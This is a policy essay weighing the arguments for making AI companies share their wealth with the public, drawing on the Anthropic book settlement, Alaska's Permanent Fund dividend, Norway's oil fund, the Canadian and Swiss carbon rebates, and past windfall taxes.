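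On 20 July 2026 a judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement of the copyright lawsuit against Anthropic, which pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). It is the largest payment so far and came from the part of the case that Anthropic lost. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026).

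The settlement shows that companies can find and pay hundreds of thousands of rights holders, which counts against the argument that paying for data is impractical. But it compensates authors for piracy, not for training. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic owes nothing for training on a book it bought second-hand and scanned, and the settlement paid nothing to people who wrote web pages. The whole sum is less than 0.2% of the $800 billion that the Sanders bill would take from Anthropic. The public can find a claim fair even if a court rejects it, but current law gives data owners a much smaller claim than the word "stolen" suggests.

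The matching policy is a licence payment to the people whose work a company uses. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but found that individual authors usually held the rights and that no organisation could negotiate for all of them. RadicalxChange wants an exception to antitrust law so that creators can bargain together, as American farm cooperatives have been able to do since 1922. It cites a method by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez for dividing the money based on the proportions of each kind of data in the training mix. For example, if contributors were due $10 billion in total and code made up a fifth of the mix, programmers might share about $2 billion.

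*Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, combines the data claim with an equal dividend. It proposes a fund inspired by Alaska's, into which companies would pay a tiny fee for each word or pixel their models produce. This is simpler than tracing each contribution, but a prolific photographer would receive the same amount as someone who has never posted a picture. The proposal therefore loses the main attraction of the data claim, which is that people get paid for what they did.

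### Lost jobs

The claim for lost jobs is that AI makes some workers' skills worthless through no fault of theirs, and the people who gain from the change should make up the losses. Someone can accept this while believing that the founders earned every dollar. Paine is also a source for this claim. He wrote that civilisation should leave nobody worse off than if they had been born before it, and he described his payments as compensation for a loss.

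Critics usually object that new technology has always put people out of work, and that carmakers did not owe blacksmiths a pension. It is also hard to prove that AI caused a job loss. A firm that uses AI instead of hiring a graduate dismisses no one, and a firm that was failing anyway may blame AI. Supporters can answer that a society may insure people against a risk without proving who caused each case, as it does with unemployment benefits. But AI companies need not be the ones to fund this insurance, so the claim is a strong reason to help workers and a weaker reason to tax a particular company's stock.

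The argument from job losses leads to aid for displaced workers, such as wage insurance, retraining or longer unemployment benefits. A universal dividend of $1,000 a year would replace very little of a paralegal's lost salary and would also go to engineers whose pay had risen. Chaudhary still uses job losses to argue for a universal dividend because he expects there may not be enough work to go around. If that happened, nearly everyone would be displaced and the two policies would be much the same, but they are very different while most people still have jobs.

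### Who would be paid

The difference between the claims is easiest to see in the people they would pay. The four people below are hypothetical.

| | Shared inheritance | Public investment | Unpaid data | Lost jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired nurse in Ohio who has published nothing | Equal dividend | Benefits through the US budget | Nothing | Nothing |
| Novelist in Ohio whose books trained a model | Equal dividend | Benefits through the US budget | Licence payment | Aid if sales collapse |
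| Paralegal in Ohio replaced by a chatbot | Equal dividend | Benefits through the US budget | Nothing | Aid until re-employed |
| Programmer in Lagos whose code trained a model | A share in principle, nothing from a US fund | Nothing from US spending | Licence payment | Aid if displaced, but it is unclear who pays |

A government could act on several of these claims at once, but they would all be paid from the same money. Licence fees are a cost to the company, so the more it pays the novelist and the programmer, the less its shares are worth to a fund that pays the nurse.

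## What resource dividends and carbon rebates show

Supporters of a levy on AI companies have to persuade people that the public owned part of the wealth from the start. Alaska and Norway did not need that argument because their governments owned the oil before companies drilled for it. Canada and Switzerland are closer comparisons for an AI levy because their governments put a new charge on the carbon in fuel and paid much of the money back to residents. These four schemes have been through elections, lawsuits and referendums, which an experiment with six dollars at stake cannot reproduce. But they differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of any one feature.

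### State-owned oil and the vote of 1976

When Alaska became a state in 1959, Congress let it choose more than 100 million acres of federal land to take over. The state's choices included Prudhoe Bay, on the Arctic coast, where drillers struck one of the largest oilfields in North America in 1967. Because the state owned the land, oil companies had to lease it and agree, before pumping any oil, to pay a *royalty*, a fixed share of the oil's value. The state could therefore give the public a share without taking anything more from the companies afterwards.

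Alaska is the standard example of a resource that the public already owned, but the state's title to the land was disputed. Alaska Native peoples had lived there for thousands of years and claimed it. Congress settled their claims in 1971 with about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion, six years before the oil began to flow.

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for leases in a single auction, and the state spent the money within a few years. Jay Hammond, who became governor in 1974, wanted to keep the state from spending some of its future oil royalties. He told legislators that the revenues "belong to future generations of Alaskans as well as ourselves". According to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the plan was meant to save for the future and prevent wasteful spending.

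The state constitution banned laws that reserve revenue for a special purpose, because its framers thought legislators should decide each year how to spend the state's money. Hammond therefore needed a constitutional amendment, which required a popular vote. Alaskans approved it in 1976 by 75,588 votes to 38,518, a majority of just under two-thirds, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*.

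The amendment sends at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and lease payments into the Permanent Fund. Suppose a company pumps a barrel of oil worth $80 on a lease with a royalty of one-eighth. The state receives $10, of which at least $2.50 goes into the fund and the rest into the ordinary budget. The fund invests its money, and nobody can spend the *principal* (the sum paid in) without another amendment.

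Hammond had asked for a smaller percentage of a wider base that included taxes on oil production. Cole recounts in *The Permanent Fund at 50* that the Senate removed the taxes on the last day of the session, and the House accepted the change to save the rest of the proposal. The senators simply didn't want to lock up so much money, but as a result the required deposits come from what Alaska earns as a landlord, not from the taxes it imposes. People who dislike taxes on business can therefore still approve of the deposits, because the state is collecting rent.

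### A dividend that favoured long-time residents

The amendment did not require payments to residents. In 1980 legislators decided to pay out part of the fund's earnings, and they wanted to favour long-term residents. Each adult would receive one unit, worth $50 in the first year, for every year of residence since statehood (*Zobel v. Williams*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1982). In the Alaska Supreme Court's *Williams v. Zobel*, two judges who objected to the plan pointed out that one resident would receive $1,050 and another $50 solely because the first had lived in Alaska twenty years longer.

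Their colleagues upheld the plan. The Zobels, two residents who had arrived in 1978, took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which halted the payments while it considered the case. In June 1982 the Court ruled that the plan violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected to the "fixed, permanent distinctions" that the law drew among genuine residents. Alaska had defended the plan partly as a reward for long-time residents' contributions to the state, but the justices did not accept that a state may divide public benefits on this basis.

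Alaska's legislators planned in 1980 to pay larger dividends to longer-term residents, because they thought people who had put up with the early years had earned more of the oil money. Two newcomers challenged the plan, and a federal court struck it down. That left membership in the state, which all residents share equally, as the basis for the dividend. The legislature switched to equal payments, and the first dividends, of $1,000 each, went out in 1982. The equal share thus resulted from a lawsuit, although admirers of the Alaskan model often praise it as the model's central idea.

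### How Alaska calculated the payment

For more than thirty years, the state worked out the dividend with a formula that is still on the books:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five years and take 21% of the total.
2. Move half of that amount into a separate account for dividends.
3. Divide the account by the number of eligible residents.

If the fund earned $15 billion over five years, 21% would be $3.15 billion, half of that would be $1.575 billion, and 630,000 residents would receive $2,500 each. Since 20% of a five-year total is one average year's income, the formula pays out slightly more than half of an average year's income. Using five years of income keeps one bad year in the stock market from wiping out the payment. The 21% can't exceed the latest year's income plus whatever is left in the *earnings reserve*, the account that holds the fund's investment income until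 legislators spend it.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that Alaskans came to regard the dividend as theirs. In 1999 state leaders asked voters whether to use part of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget after paying dividends, and about 83% said no. In a 2017 telephone poll, Alaska voters said by roughly two to one that they would rather have a state income tax than lose the dividend, even though Alaska has no income tax. But the poll's sponsor, the Economic Security Project, campaigns for cash payments and wanted this result, and people often say they would prefer a tax without expecting to pay it. The 1999 result is harder to dismiss as a statement made without expecting consequences, although some of those voters may have been expressing distrust of legislators more than a belief about ownership.

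### The cut of 2016 and the court's answer

Although a formula set the dividend, legislators had approved the transfer to the dividend account every year since 1982, apparently to avoid a clash with the ban on reserved revenue. This left the transfer open to a veto, which mattered little while oil money was plentiful. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, legislators approved about $1.362 billion, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of it, leaving $695.65 million. Each Alaskan received $1,022, about half of what they had expected. An override needed three-quarters of the legislature, and legislators never voted on one.

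Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, sued with two Republican former legislators. They argued that the 1976 amendment lets the fund's income go wherever the law directs, so the formula should operate automatically and no governor should be able to veto the result. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. The justices found no sign that the voters of 1976 had meant to exempt the fund's income, as well as the deposits into it, from the annual budget. A legislative report from the time had described the aim as giving future legislatures "the maximum flexibility", with a dividend as one of several possible uses. The justices also said they were not ruling on the merits of the dividend.

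Since then, legislators have still been unable to spend the fund's principal, and few Alaskan politicians propose that they should. The dividend, however, has to win a majority and survive any veto every year, and it competes with schools, prisons and roads for money. Walker abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that year after promising to pay the full amount under the formula. Payments since then have ranged from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022, which included some energy relief.

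Alaska's strongest sign of legitimacy, among those listed in the first section, is survival. The state has paid a dividend every year since 1982, under governors and legislative majorities of different parties. The size of the payment has been much less protected than its existence.

### The dividend fight of 2026

Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that the legislature set the amount of this year's payment in a budget bill and that payments start on 1 October. Alaskans know about this money, and in White's *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (2026), an Anchorage financial adviser recommends splitting it into three equal parts of $400 for spending, saving and splurging.

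Alaska's Permanent Fund was worth about $91.9 billion at the end of June, after a return of 12.42%, according to Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026), a local report drafted by AI. Under the current rule, the state withdraws 5% of the fund's value a year, or about $4 billion. This withdrawal now provides more of the state's unrestricted revenue than oil does. The $1,000 dividend cost about $674 million, roughly a sixth of the withdrawal. The governor had originally proposed spending more than $2.3 billion on dividends of about $3,400 each.

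Most of the earnings therefore pay for government, which leaves defenders of the dividend like owners whose income someone else is spending. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, argues that cutting the payment to fund the state falls hardest on middle- and lower-income families. He notes that the richest fifth of American households average about $10,200 a year from interest, dividends, rent and similar income, against about $1,300 for the middle fifth. For many Alaskan families the dividend fills some of that gap. His argument has force because a cut of $1,000 per person takes the same sum from a cleaner and a surgeon, whereas an income tax would take more from the surgeon. Someone who relies on state services could answer that larger dividends would mean fewer services.

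Alaska's constitution stops legislators from spending the fund's principal but hasn't made them maintain its value. Inflation reduces what the principal can buy unless the state tops it up from earnings, and the state skipped its regular top-up in each of the two years before this one. The fund's board calculates that Alaska has underfunded these top-ups by about $4.6 billion over the past decade. Legislators dispute the figure because they count a $4 billion transfer made in 2022 as an advance payment, which would reduce the gap to about $573 million.

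In November, Alaskans elected Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, their first Democratic governor in decades (Scripps News, *Democratic gains expand as Alaska elects first Democratic governor in decades*, 2026). He inherits the state's argument over its resource dividend.

### Norway's fund without cheques

Norway also settled ownership early, claiming its seabed in 1963, six years before drillers made the first big find in the North Sea. It set up a fund by law in 1990 and began paying oil revenue into it in 1996. The fund now holds well over $300,000 for each Norwegian but has never paid them a dividend. The money reaches them through the national budget, where it pays for roughly a fifth of public spending.

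Every Norwegian has a large notional stake in the country's oil fund but no way to cash it, which gives them grounds to complain. The arrangement has lasted partly because of a rule that most parties in parliament accepted in 2001. Over time, governments may spend only the fund's expected return, which they set at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. The yearly argument over spending is therefore about a percentage, and the public can see when politicians break the rule. Anyone can look up the fund's holdings and follow its value on its website. The fund invests only abroad and holds small stakes in thousands of companies, so it gives politicians little control over business at home.

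Trust probably matters more than any of this. Norwegians have generous public services and, by international standards, a good deal of confidence in the people who run them, so money in the budget feels closer to money in hand. They may also accept the fund because of the preference for equality they showed in the experiment with the two workers. Another country could copy the fund's statute without having any of these conditions. If its citizens expected politicians to waste the proceeds, it would need direct payments more than Norway does, and Norway's record is weak evidence that it could do without them.

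In Norway too, people disagree about the oil fund. The right-wing Progress Party campaigned for years to spend more of the money, and activists have attacked the fund over the companies it invests in. But a serious proposal to close the fund and divide the money would be a surprise, whereas disputes over the size of Alaska's dividend are common.

### Carbon rebates in Canada and Switzerland

Economists who favour a tax on carbon emissions have long hoped to make it popular by returning the money in equal payments. Because the rich burn more fuel, most households would get back more than they paid and would then defend the tax. Surveys about hypothetical policies encouraged this hope. Matto Mildenberger and three other political scientists (2022) tested it in the only two countries that had adopted such rebates.

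**What people received.** Canada's federal government introduced its carbon charge in 2019, at 20 Canadian dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own. It returned the revenue to the province it came from. Each household's rebate depended on how many adults and children it had, with 10% extra in rural areas, and at first arrived as a credit on one adult's income tax return. About 80% of households got back more than they paid. Switzerland has had a carbon charge since 2008 and returns roughly two-thirds of the revenue to businesses and the public, with every resident getting the same amount. In 2019 this was 5.35 francs a month, given as a discount on health insurance.

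Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020, beginning before the carbon charge took effect. After the first rebates went out, 75% of respondents in Saskatchewan correctly said they had received one, compared with only 55% in Ontario. More than a tenth of respondents in British Columbia and Alberta, where there was no federal rebate at the time, thought they had received one.

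| | Saskatchewan | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Knew they had received a rebate | 75% | 55% |
| Average true rebate (Canadian dollars) | 444 | 217 |
| Average estimate | 268 | 149 |
| Average estimate among those who knew they had one | 315 | 198 |
| Guessed within 100 dollars of their own rebate | 19% | 24% |

The Swiss knew even less about their carbon rebate after receiving it for more than ten years. In a December 2019 survey of 1,050 residents, 12% knew that the public got the money back, and 85% did not know that it came off their health insurance bills. Only 13% picked the right range for the amount.

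Support for the charge barely changed in Ontario, and in Saskatchewan it rose by five points over the whole period, to 32%. Party loyalty affected support far more than the rebates did. At the end of the study, 81% of Liberal voters in Saskatchewan supported carbon pricing, compared with 13% of Conservative voters, though both groups received the same rebates.

Mildenberger and colleagues tested whether telling people the size of their rebate would raise support for the carbon charge. They showed half of a group of 605 Canadians a mock tax return with their household's true rebate. These people raised their estimates of the rebate, but they supported the charge no more than the others did. They also became less likely to believe that the rebate covered what the charge cost them, although most of them were in fact coming out ahead. This shift was concentrated among Conservative supporters.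 Perhaps an exact figure for the rebate made people think harder about their fuel bills, about which they had seen no exact figure but a lot of hostile advertising.

The Swiss experiment went somewhat better. The researchers asked half of the respondents to fetch their insurance forms and look up the discount. This raised support for the existing scheme by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest effect, but did not raise support for either a small or a large increase in the charge. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the charge and the rebate.

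These experiments varied what people knew about a payment they were already getting, but did not vary the payment itself or compare a tax credit with a cheque. Canada eventually made the money easier to see by paying it straight to households every three months from July 2022 and labelling the deposits "Canada Carbon Rebate" in 2024. By then the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, was campaigning to "axe the tax". The Liberal government had also weakened its own case in October 2023 by pausing the charge on heating oil, which is common in the Atlantic provinces. Many households elsewhere that heated with gas asked why they still had to pay.

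Mark Carney, also a Liberal, became prime minister on 14 March 2025 and set the consumer charge to zero that day, with effect from 1 April. Large industrial emitters continued to pay theirs. The last household rebate went out later in April. The party that had created Canada's consumer charge removed it before an election, so it is unknown whether its opponents would have kept it. High inflation had made any charge on fuel harder to defend, so the rebate may have failed in unusually bad conditions. But the rebate did not save the charge even though it was worth more than most households paid.

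### Whether people guard oil money as their own

A common theory about oil states makes Alaskans' attachment to their dividend surprising. The theory is that governments with oil revenue don't need to tax much, so citizens, who never held the money, have less reason to watch how politicians spend it. Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, describes this as perhaps the dominant explanation in political science for why windfalls lead to bad government. If it is right, citizens might not care if officials misused a public fund of AI shares.

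Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested the theory on 1,863 people during a public awareness campaign in Indonesia. She randomly assigned participants to consider local government money as either a windfall or taxes, and measured their willingness to monitor the government, take political action and support incumbents. According to a summary in the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, people in the tax group were more motivated to monitor and punish the government. Other researchers later reanalysed her data with her own code and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of such checks. The reanalysis supports her calculations but did not repeat the experiment.

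Experiments in Ghana and Uganda by Brandon de la Cuesta, Lucy Martin, Helen Milner and Daniel Nielson had different results. They compared taxes with oil revenue and foreign aid, and found little consistent difference in how far people wanted to hold politicians to account. The researchers think a sense of ownership drives people to act, and that people can feel they own oil money or aid without having paid it in.

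That explanation fits Alaska better than the theory about taxes does. Alaskans never held the oil money themselves, but they receive the dividend each year, and every resident knows how much a cut costs them. When Walker halved the payment, people reacted much as they might to a tax. The same explanation would predict that people watch the earnings that go straight into the budget less closely, and Alaskans do seem to argue about that part mainly when it competes with the dividend.

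### Which features helped

The four schemes compare as follows.

| | Alaska | Norway | Canada | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the public own the source beforehand? | Yes | Yes | No, a new charge | No, a new charge |
| Who gets what? | Equal sums since 1982 | Nothing individually | Sums by household size and province | Equal sums per person |
| How does it arrive? | Yearly payment | Public services | Tax credit, then direct deposits | Discount on health insurance |
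| Is there a separate fund? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What happened? | Fund intact, payment in dispute | Fund intact | Consumer charge ended in 2025 | Still running, but voters refused an increase |

**Prior public title** goes with survival in every case. But when the state owns the resource, residents also don't get a bill. Alaskans see the dividend and never see a royalty, whereas Canadian drivers saw the carbon charge at every fill-up and the rebate a few times a year at most. The table therefore can't separate the effect of public ownership from the effect of having no visible payer. With a levy on AI shares, as with Alaska's royalties, most voters would never see a bill. But shareholders would, and the levy would lack the prior public title that made the royalties hard to resent.

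Equal shares gave Alaskans a simple rule and gave people of all incomes a reason to defend the same payment. The Swiss also get equal shares, but most of them don't know it. Equality seems to help only once people know about the payment, and Canada's carbon tax exemption for heating oil suggests that people notice unequal treatment faster than equal treatment.

The evidence on **visibility** is the most mixed. Alaska's dividend arrives each autumn under its own name, which has made Alaskans keen to defend it, and hiding the Swiss rebate in insurance bills clearly did not help that scheme. But Canada's carbon charge ended even though its rebate had become more visible. A visible payment may win support when people don't notice the cost, but when they do, it may lead them to compare the two, which the Canadian experiment suggests they do badly. Visibility also makes cuts politically harder,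 since recipients punish a reduction in a payment they can see. Norwegian ministers, by contrast, can adjust what they spend from their fund by a fraction of a percentage point without anyone's bank balance falling on a particular day.

Keeping revenue in a separate fund protects it. Alaska's and Norway's funds have both survived every change of government since they were created. Carbon revenue was paid out almost as soon as it came in, so the two rebate schemes never built up savings that a later majority would inherit or be embarrassed to spend. Timing also helped in Alaska, where voters locked up the royalties in 1976, before most of the money had arrived and before anyone had got used to spending it.

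Constitutional protection for a fund doesn't cover the dividends people expect from it unless the constitution guarantees those too. In the late 1990s, a committee of the Alaska House proposed such a guarantee in the Alaska Legislature's *CS for House Joint Resolution No. 2S(STA)*, which would also have protected the fund against inflation. The state's constitution still doesn't guarantee the dividend. The yearly withdrawal from the fund is the state's largest source of unrestricted revenue, and legislators would have to give up control of part of it to add a guarantee.

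## What windfall taxes show

Alaska and Norway settled the public's share of their oil before companies pumped it. A *windfall tax*, a special tax on profits that a government judges to be unexpected or above a normal return, usually comes after companies have made the money. It is therefore a closer parallel to a levy on AI fortunes, since those fortunes already exist. *Is it time for a windfall tax?* (Adam, 2022) describes the typical version as a one-off, retrospective tax on a group that has received a windfall, and notes that a tax can have only some of these features. Of the four taxes below, only the British levy of 1997 had all of them.

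### How the tax works

A government first has to decide how much profit is ordinary. It can choose a *base period*, some years before the windfall, and treat the average profit of those years as normal. Or it can set a *normal return*, a percentage of the money invested in the business. It then counts the profit above that line and applies a rate:

tax = rate × (profit − ordinary profit)

If profit is below the line, the tax is zero.

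Calder, a hypothetical chipmaker, has $10 billion invested. Its profits averaged $2 billion a year before a boom and reached $7 billion during it. If a 25% windfall tax applies to profit above the pre-boom average, Calder owes a quarter of $5 billion, or $1.25 billion. If the tax applies to profit above a normal return of 10% on investment, Calder owes a quarter of $6 billion, or $1.5 billion. The second method raises the bill by a fifth, and companies lobby hard over which is used. The first method may not work for a young company, which may have no pre-boom profits to average.

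Suppose Calder had put its $10 billion into developing AI models instead. Investors expect enormous profits in the 2030s and value the company at $800 billion, up from $100 billion a year earlier. This year it sells $20 billion of services and spends $20.5 billion.

| | Calder the chipmaker | Calder the AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all shares | $80 billion | $800 billion |
| Profit this year | $7 billion | −$0.5 billion |
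| Ordinary profit (10% of $10 billion) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Profit above the line | $6 billion | None |
| Windfall tax at 25% | $1.5 billion | Nothing |

The AI developer's shareholders are $700 billion richer on paper, but a higher tax rate would make no difference because the company, like Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, has no operating profit to tax. The government could wait until the company makes a profit, but by then many early owners may have sold, and the tax would fall on whoever bought their shares.

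### Britain's privatised utilities, 1997

Conservative governments in the 1980s and 1990s sold Britain's state-owned telephone, gas, airport, water, electricity and railway companies by offering shares to the public. Many then made far larger profits than the sale price had implied. According to *They lost the argument, now they must pay the price* (Harrison 1997), the opposition Labour Party hinted at a levy in its 1992 manifesto and made it a firm commitment a year later. Labour won the May 1997 election, and on 2 July the new chancellor (finance minister), Gordon Brown, announced the details of the levy.

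The *Finance (No. 2) Act 1997* charged each company 23% of its windfall. The windfall was the gap between the value placed on the company when the government sold it and a higher value based on its later profits. The higher value was nine times the company's average yearly profit after tax, over up to four years following the sale. If the government had sold a company for £1 billion and it then earned £200 million a year after tax, the higher value was £1.8 billion, the windfall was £800 million and the tax was £184 million.

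This looks like a tax on a company's value, but it works as a tax on profits. If *F* is the sale price and *P* is the total profit over four years, then

tax = 0.23 × (9P/4 − F) = 0.5175 × (P − 4F/9)

The levy was therefore the same as a tax of about 52% on annual profit above 11% of the sale price. In 2013 the US Supreme Court relied on this kind of algebra in ruling that the levy counted as a tax on profits, in a case about an American company that part-owned a British utility. A company that had made no profit would have paid nothing in 1997, whatever its shares were worth.

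Brown blamed the state as well as the companies when he justified the levy. He told Parliament that he had weighed the utilities' "undervaluation and under-regulation at the time of privatisation", according to Hansard (1997), the official record of debates. The levy was to raise £5.2 billion in two instalments, £2.1 billion of it from electricity companies and £1.65 billion from water companies. British Gas, by then split in two, faced the biggest bill, £704 million in total (The Independent's *Water and power companies to bear brunt of pounds 5.2bn bill* (1997)). Brown assigned £3.5 billion to a jobs programme for young and long-term unemployed people, £1.3 billion to school buildings and equipment, and £400 million to helping lone parents and disabled people into work.

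The polling evidence from that year is favourable but indirect. During the election campaign, a Harris poll reported in The Independent found that 57% of voters knew the levy was a Labour policy, the highest share for any pledge it tested, but this measured awareness rather than support. In late July, MORI (1997) found that 56% thought the Budget containing the levy was good for the country and 20% thought it was bad. Only 29% thought it was good for them personally, so many of the Budget's supporters did not expect to gain from it. But the Budget also cut the tax on household fuel and gave schools and hospitals more money, and MORI didn't ask about the levy separately.

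The utilities campaigned against the levy, calling it a tax on 12 million shareholders and 25 million customers. Harrison, who thought the intellectual case for the tax was shaky, explains that the campaign failed because the companies had lost the argument over whether they deserved their profits before the chancellor presented a formula. Newspapers had spent years attacking their "fat cat" executives, and after British Gas gave its chief executive, Cedric Brown, a 75% pay rise, critics named a pig after him. Yorkshire Water's customers queued at standpipes in the 1995 drought.

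Opponents' best objection was that the levy fell on companies, and so on their current shareholders, rather than directly on the people who had made the gains (Chennells, 1997, *The windfall tax*). Someone who bought cheap shares in 1986 and sold them in 1990 kept the whole profit, while someone who bought those shares in 1996 bore the cost. The levy went ahead despite this objection, and the companies paid it. A levy on a company that has recently listed its shares has the same flaw.

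### British oil and gas since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, oil and gas prices soared, and so did the profits of companies producing in British waters. After months of resisting Labour's calls for a windfall tax, the Conservative government introduced one in May, called the Energy Profits Levy.

The levy's rate began at 25%, rose to 35% in January 2023 and has been 38% since November 2024, according to *Oil and gas revenues* by the OBR, the government's independent forecaster. Producers already paid 40% on their profits, so the total is now 78%. The levy covers all profits from extracting British oil and gas, with no exemption for profits at the level of an earlier base period or for a normal return on investment. The word "windfall" therefore describes why the tax was introduced better than it describes which profits are taxed.

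Ministers said the money would help households with their energy bills, according to BBC News' *What is the windfall tax on oil and gas companies?*. The link was easy to grasp because the price rise that enriched the producers had also pushed up people's bills. Pollsters in 2022 consistently found more support than opposition. A Conservative government that had argued against the tax adopted it and then increased it, and the Labour government elected in 2024 increased it again. This is good evidence of broad acceptance, though both governments also needed the money. The tax had raised more than £11 billion by December 2025, and forecasters expected another £8.5 billion by 2031, according to a Treasury answer in Parallel Parliament's *Offshore Industry* (2025).

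The levy was due to expire at the end of 2025, but successive governments extended it to March 2030. It will end sooner if oil and gas prices fall below set levels for six months. A permanent tax will follow. In July the tax authority, HMRC (2026), published a draft law for a 35% charge on revenue above threshold prices that rise with inflation. If the threshold were $90 a barrel and oil sold for $110, a producer would pay 35% of the extra $20, or $7 a barrel.

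### American oil, 1980 to 1988

The American tax arose from a bargain over price controls. Since 1971 the federal government had held the price of domestic oil below the world price. In April 1979 President Carter announced that he would lift the controls in stages and asked Congress to tax the resulting gains. Oil from older wells, which producers had drilled expecting the lower price, sold for about $6 a barrel under the controls and would sell for about $24 without them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*, Congress probably would not have accepted the end of price controls without the tax.

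Despite its name, the windfall profit tax Congress passed in 1980 applied to each barrel of oil whether or not the company made much profit. The law set a base price for each type of oil, adjusted it for inflation, and taxed the difference between that and the market price. The major companies paid 70% on oil from older fields, which had an average base price of $12.81 in 1980. At that year's average world price of $32.37, the difference was $19.56 and the tax about $13.70 a barrel. The rate on newly discovered oil was much lower, eventually 22.5%, because legislators wanted companies to keep exploring.

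Americans liked the tax on oil company profits more than the lifting of oil price controls that came with it. In an AP–NBC News poll of 1,600 adults, nearly two-thirds favoured the tax and about 24% opposed it, while only 37% supported lifting the controls and half opposed it (The Michigan Daily's *Oil company profit tax has public support* (1979)). In the same poll, 54% thought the energy shortage was a hoax, and more people blamed the oil companies than the oil-producing countries for high fuel prices. Suspicion of the companies probably explains some of the support for the tax. Even in Texas, congressmen said voters strongly backed it, according to a magazine quoted by The Texas Observer (1980).

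The tax raised about $80 billion between 1980 and 1988, a fifth of the $393 billion that Congress's forecasters had expected by 1990. Companies could deduct it from their taxable income, so at the 46% corporate tax rate then in force, each dollar of windfall tax reduced a company's ordinary tax by 46 cents. After this and a smaller adjustment for government-owned oil, the net revenue was about $38 billion.

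Oil prices collapsed in 1986 while the base prices kept rising with inflation. By the spring of 1988 the average base price for oil from older fields was $19.54 a barrel, while the year's average world price was $13.25, so there was no windfall to tax. The government collected $15 million in fiscal 1987, but producers still had to fill in the forms. Congress repealed the tax in August 1988. The Congressional Research Service thinks Congress would probably have kept the tax if it had been raising significant money.

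The tax also reduced output, though the size of the reduction was estimated rather than observed. The Congressional Research Service multiplied the cut in producers' prices by a range of assumptions about how strongly producers respond to price, and estimated that the tax reduced domestic oil production by between 1.2% and 4.8% from 1980 to 1986. This case, which critics of windfall taxes often cite, shows only the effect of taxing each barrel. A tax on past profits, such as Britain's in 1997, doesn't reduce the profit from further production.

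### Australian mining, 2010

Australia's minerals belong mainly to the public, through the state governments, which charge mining companies royalties. When demand from China drove up the prices of coal and iron ore in the 2000s, royalties didn't keep pace with profits. On 2 May 2010 Kevin Rudd's Labor government announced a Resource Super Profits Tax of 40% on mining profits above a normal return. It set that return at the interest rate on long-term government bonds, then about 6%. A mine with A$1 billion invested and A$200 million of profit would have paid 40% of A$140 million, or A$56 million. The government planned to refund the royalties companies paid to the states and to credit them for part of their losses.

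On paper this was the best designed of the four taxes. It left ordinary returns alone and would have burdened struggling mines less than royalties did. Ministers presented it as "a fair return to the Australian community" (quoted in *Media framing of the Resources Super Profits Tax*). The mining industry responded with a A$100 million fund and warnings of "sovereign risk", the danger that a government changes the terms after investors have committed money. The Conversation's *Hearts, minds and hip pockets* puts the cost of the industry's advertising campaign at A$22 million over 53 days. The mining company Xstrata suspended two projects and said 3,000 jobs were at stake. The government replied with an advertisement in which an actor explained profit-based taxation with PowerPoint slides.

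Labor's poll ratings fell steeply, and some polls had the party losing 30 of its 83 seats, according to The Irish Times' *Mining magnates triumph over commies, gooses and Kevin Rudd*. The polls can't show how many voters rejected the tax itself, because they measured support for the party and Rudd had other troubles. Days before the announcement, he had shelved his plan for trading carbon emission permits, which had been central to his appeal.

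In June Labor replaced Rudd with Julia Gillard, who quickly negotiated a weaker tax with the largest miners. It took effect in July 2012, covered only coal and iron ore, and raised very little. The National Museum of Australia's *Taxing matter* recounts that the opposition leader, Tony Abbott, had called the original proposal a "big new tax". He won the 2013 election promising to abolish the weaker tax, and parliament repealed it the following year.

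### Did the state create the advantage?

In "Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?", the opening chapter of *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Scheve and Stasavage offer a theory that could explain why some of these taxes won support. They collected the top rates of income and inheritance tax in twenty countries from 1800 onwards. Neither democracy nor high inequality was a good predictor of heavy taxes on the rich. Rates were low throughout the nineteenth century, rose sharply with the two world wars, and later came down.

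Scheve and Stasavage distinguish three arguments that a tax is fair. The first is equal treatment, which suggests one rate for everybody. The second is ability to pay, since a dollar means less to a millionaire. The third is compensation, in which the rich pay more because the state has favoured them or has asked others for a sacrifice that the rich escaped. They argue that compensation has been the most persuasive. In mass wars, states conscripted workers but not capital, and bought weapons from factories whose owners profited. Even people who normally wanted one rate for everybody could then support a higher rate for the rich, because it restored equal treatment. Once the wars receded, this argument became less persuasive and taxes on the rich fell.

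Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. If so, the public's sense of fairness may create demand for these taxes without deciding whether they are imposed. Both explanations can be true, and the Australian case looks like an example of elite resources affecting the outcome.

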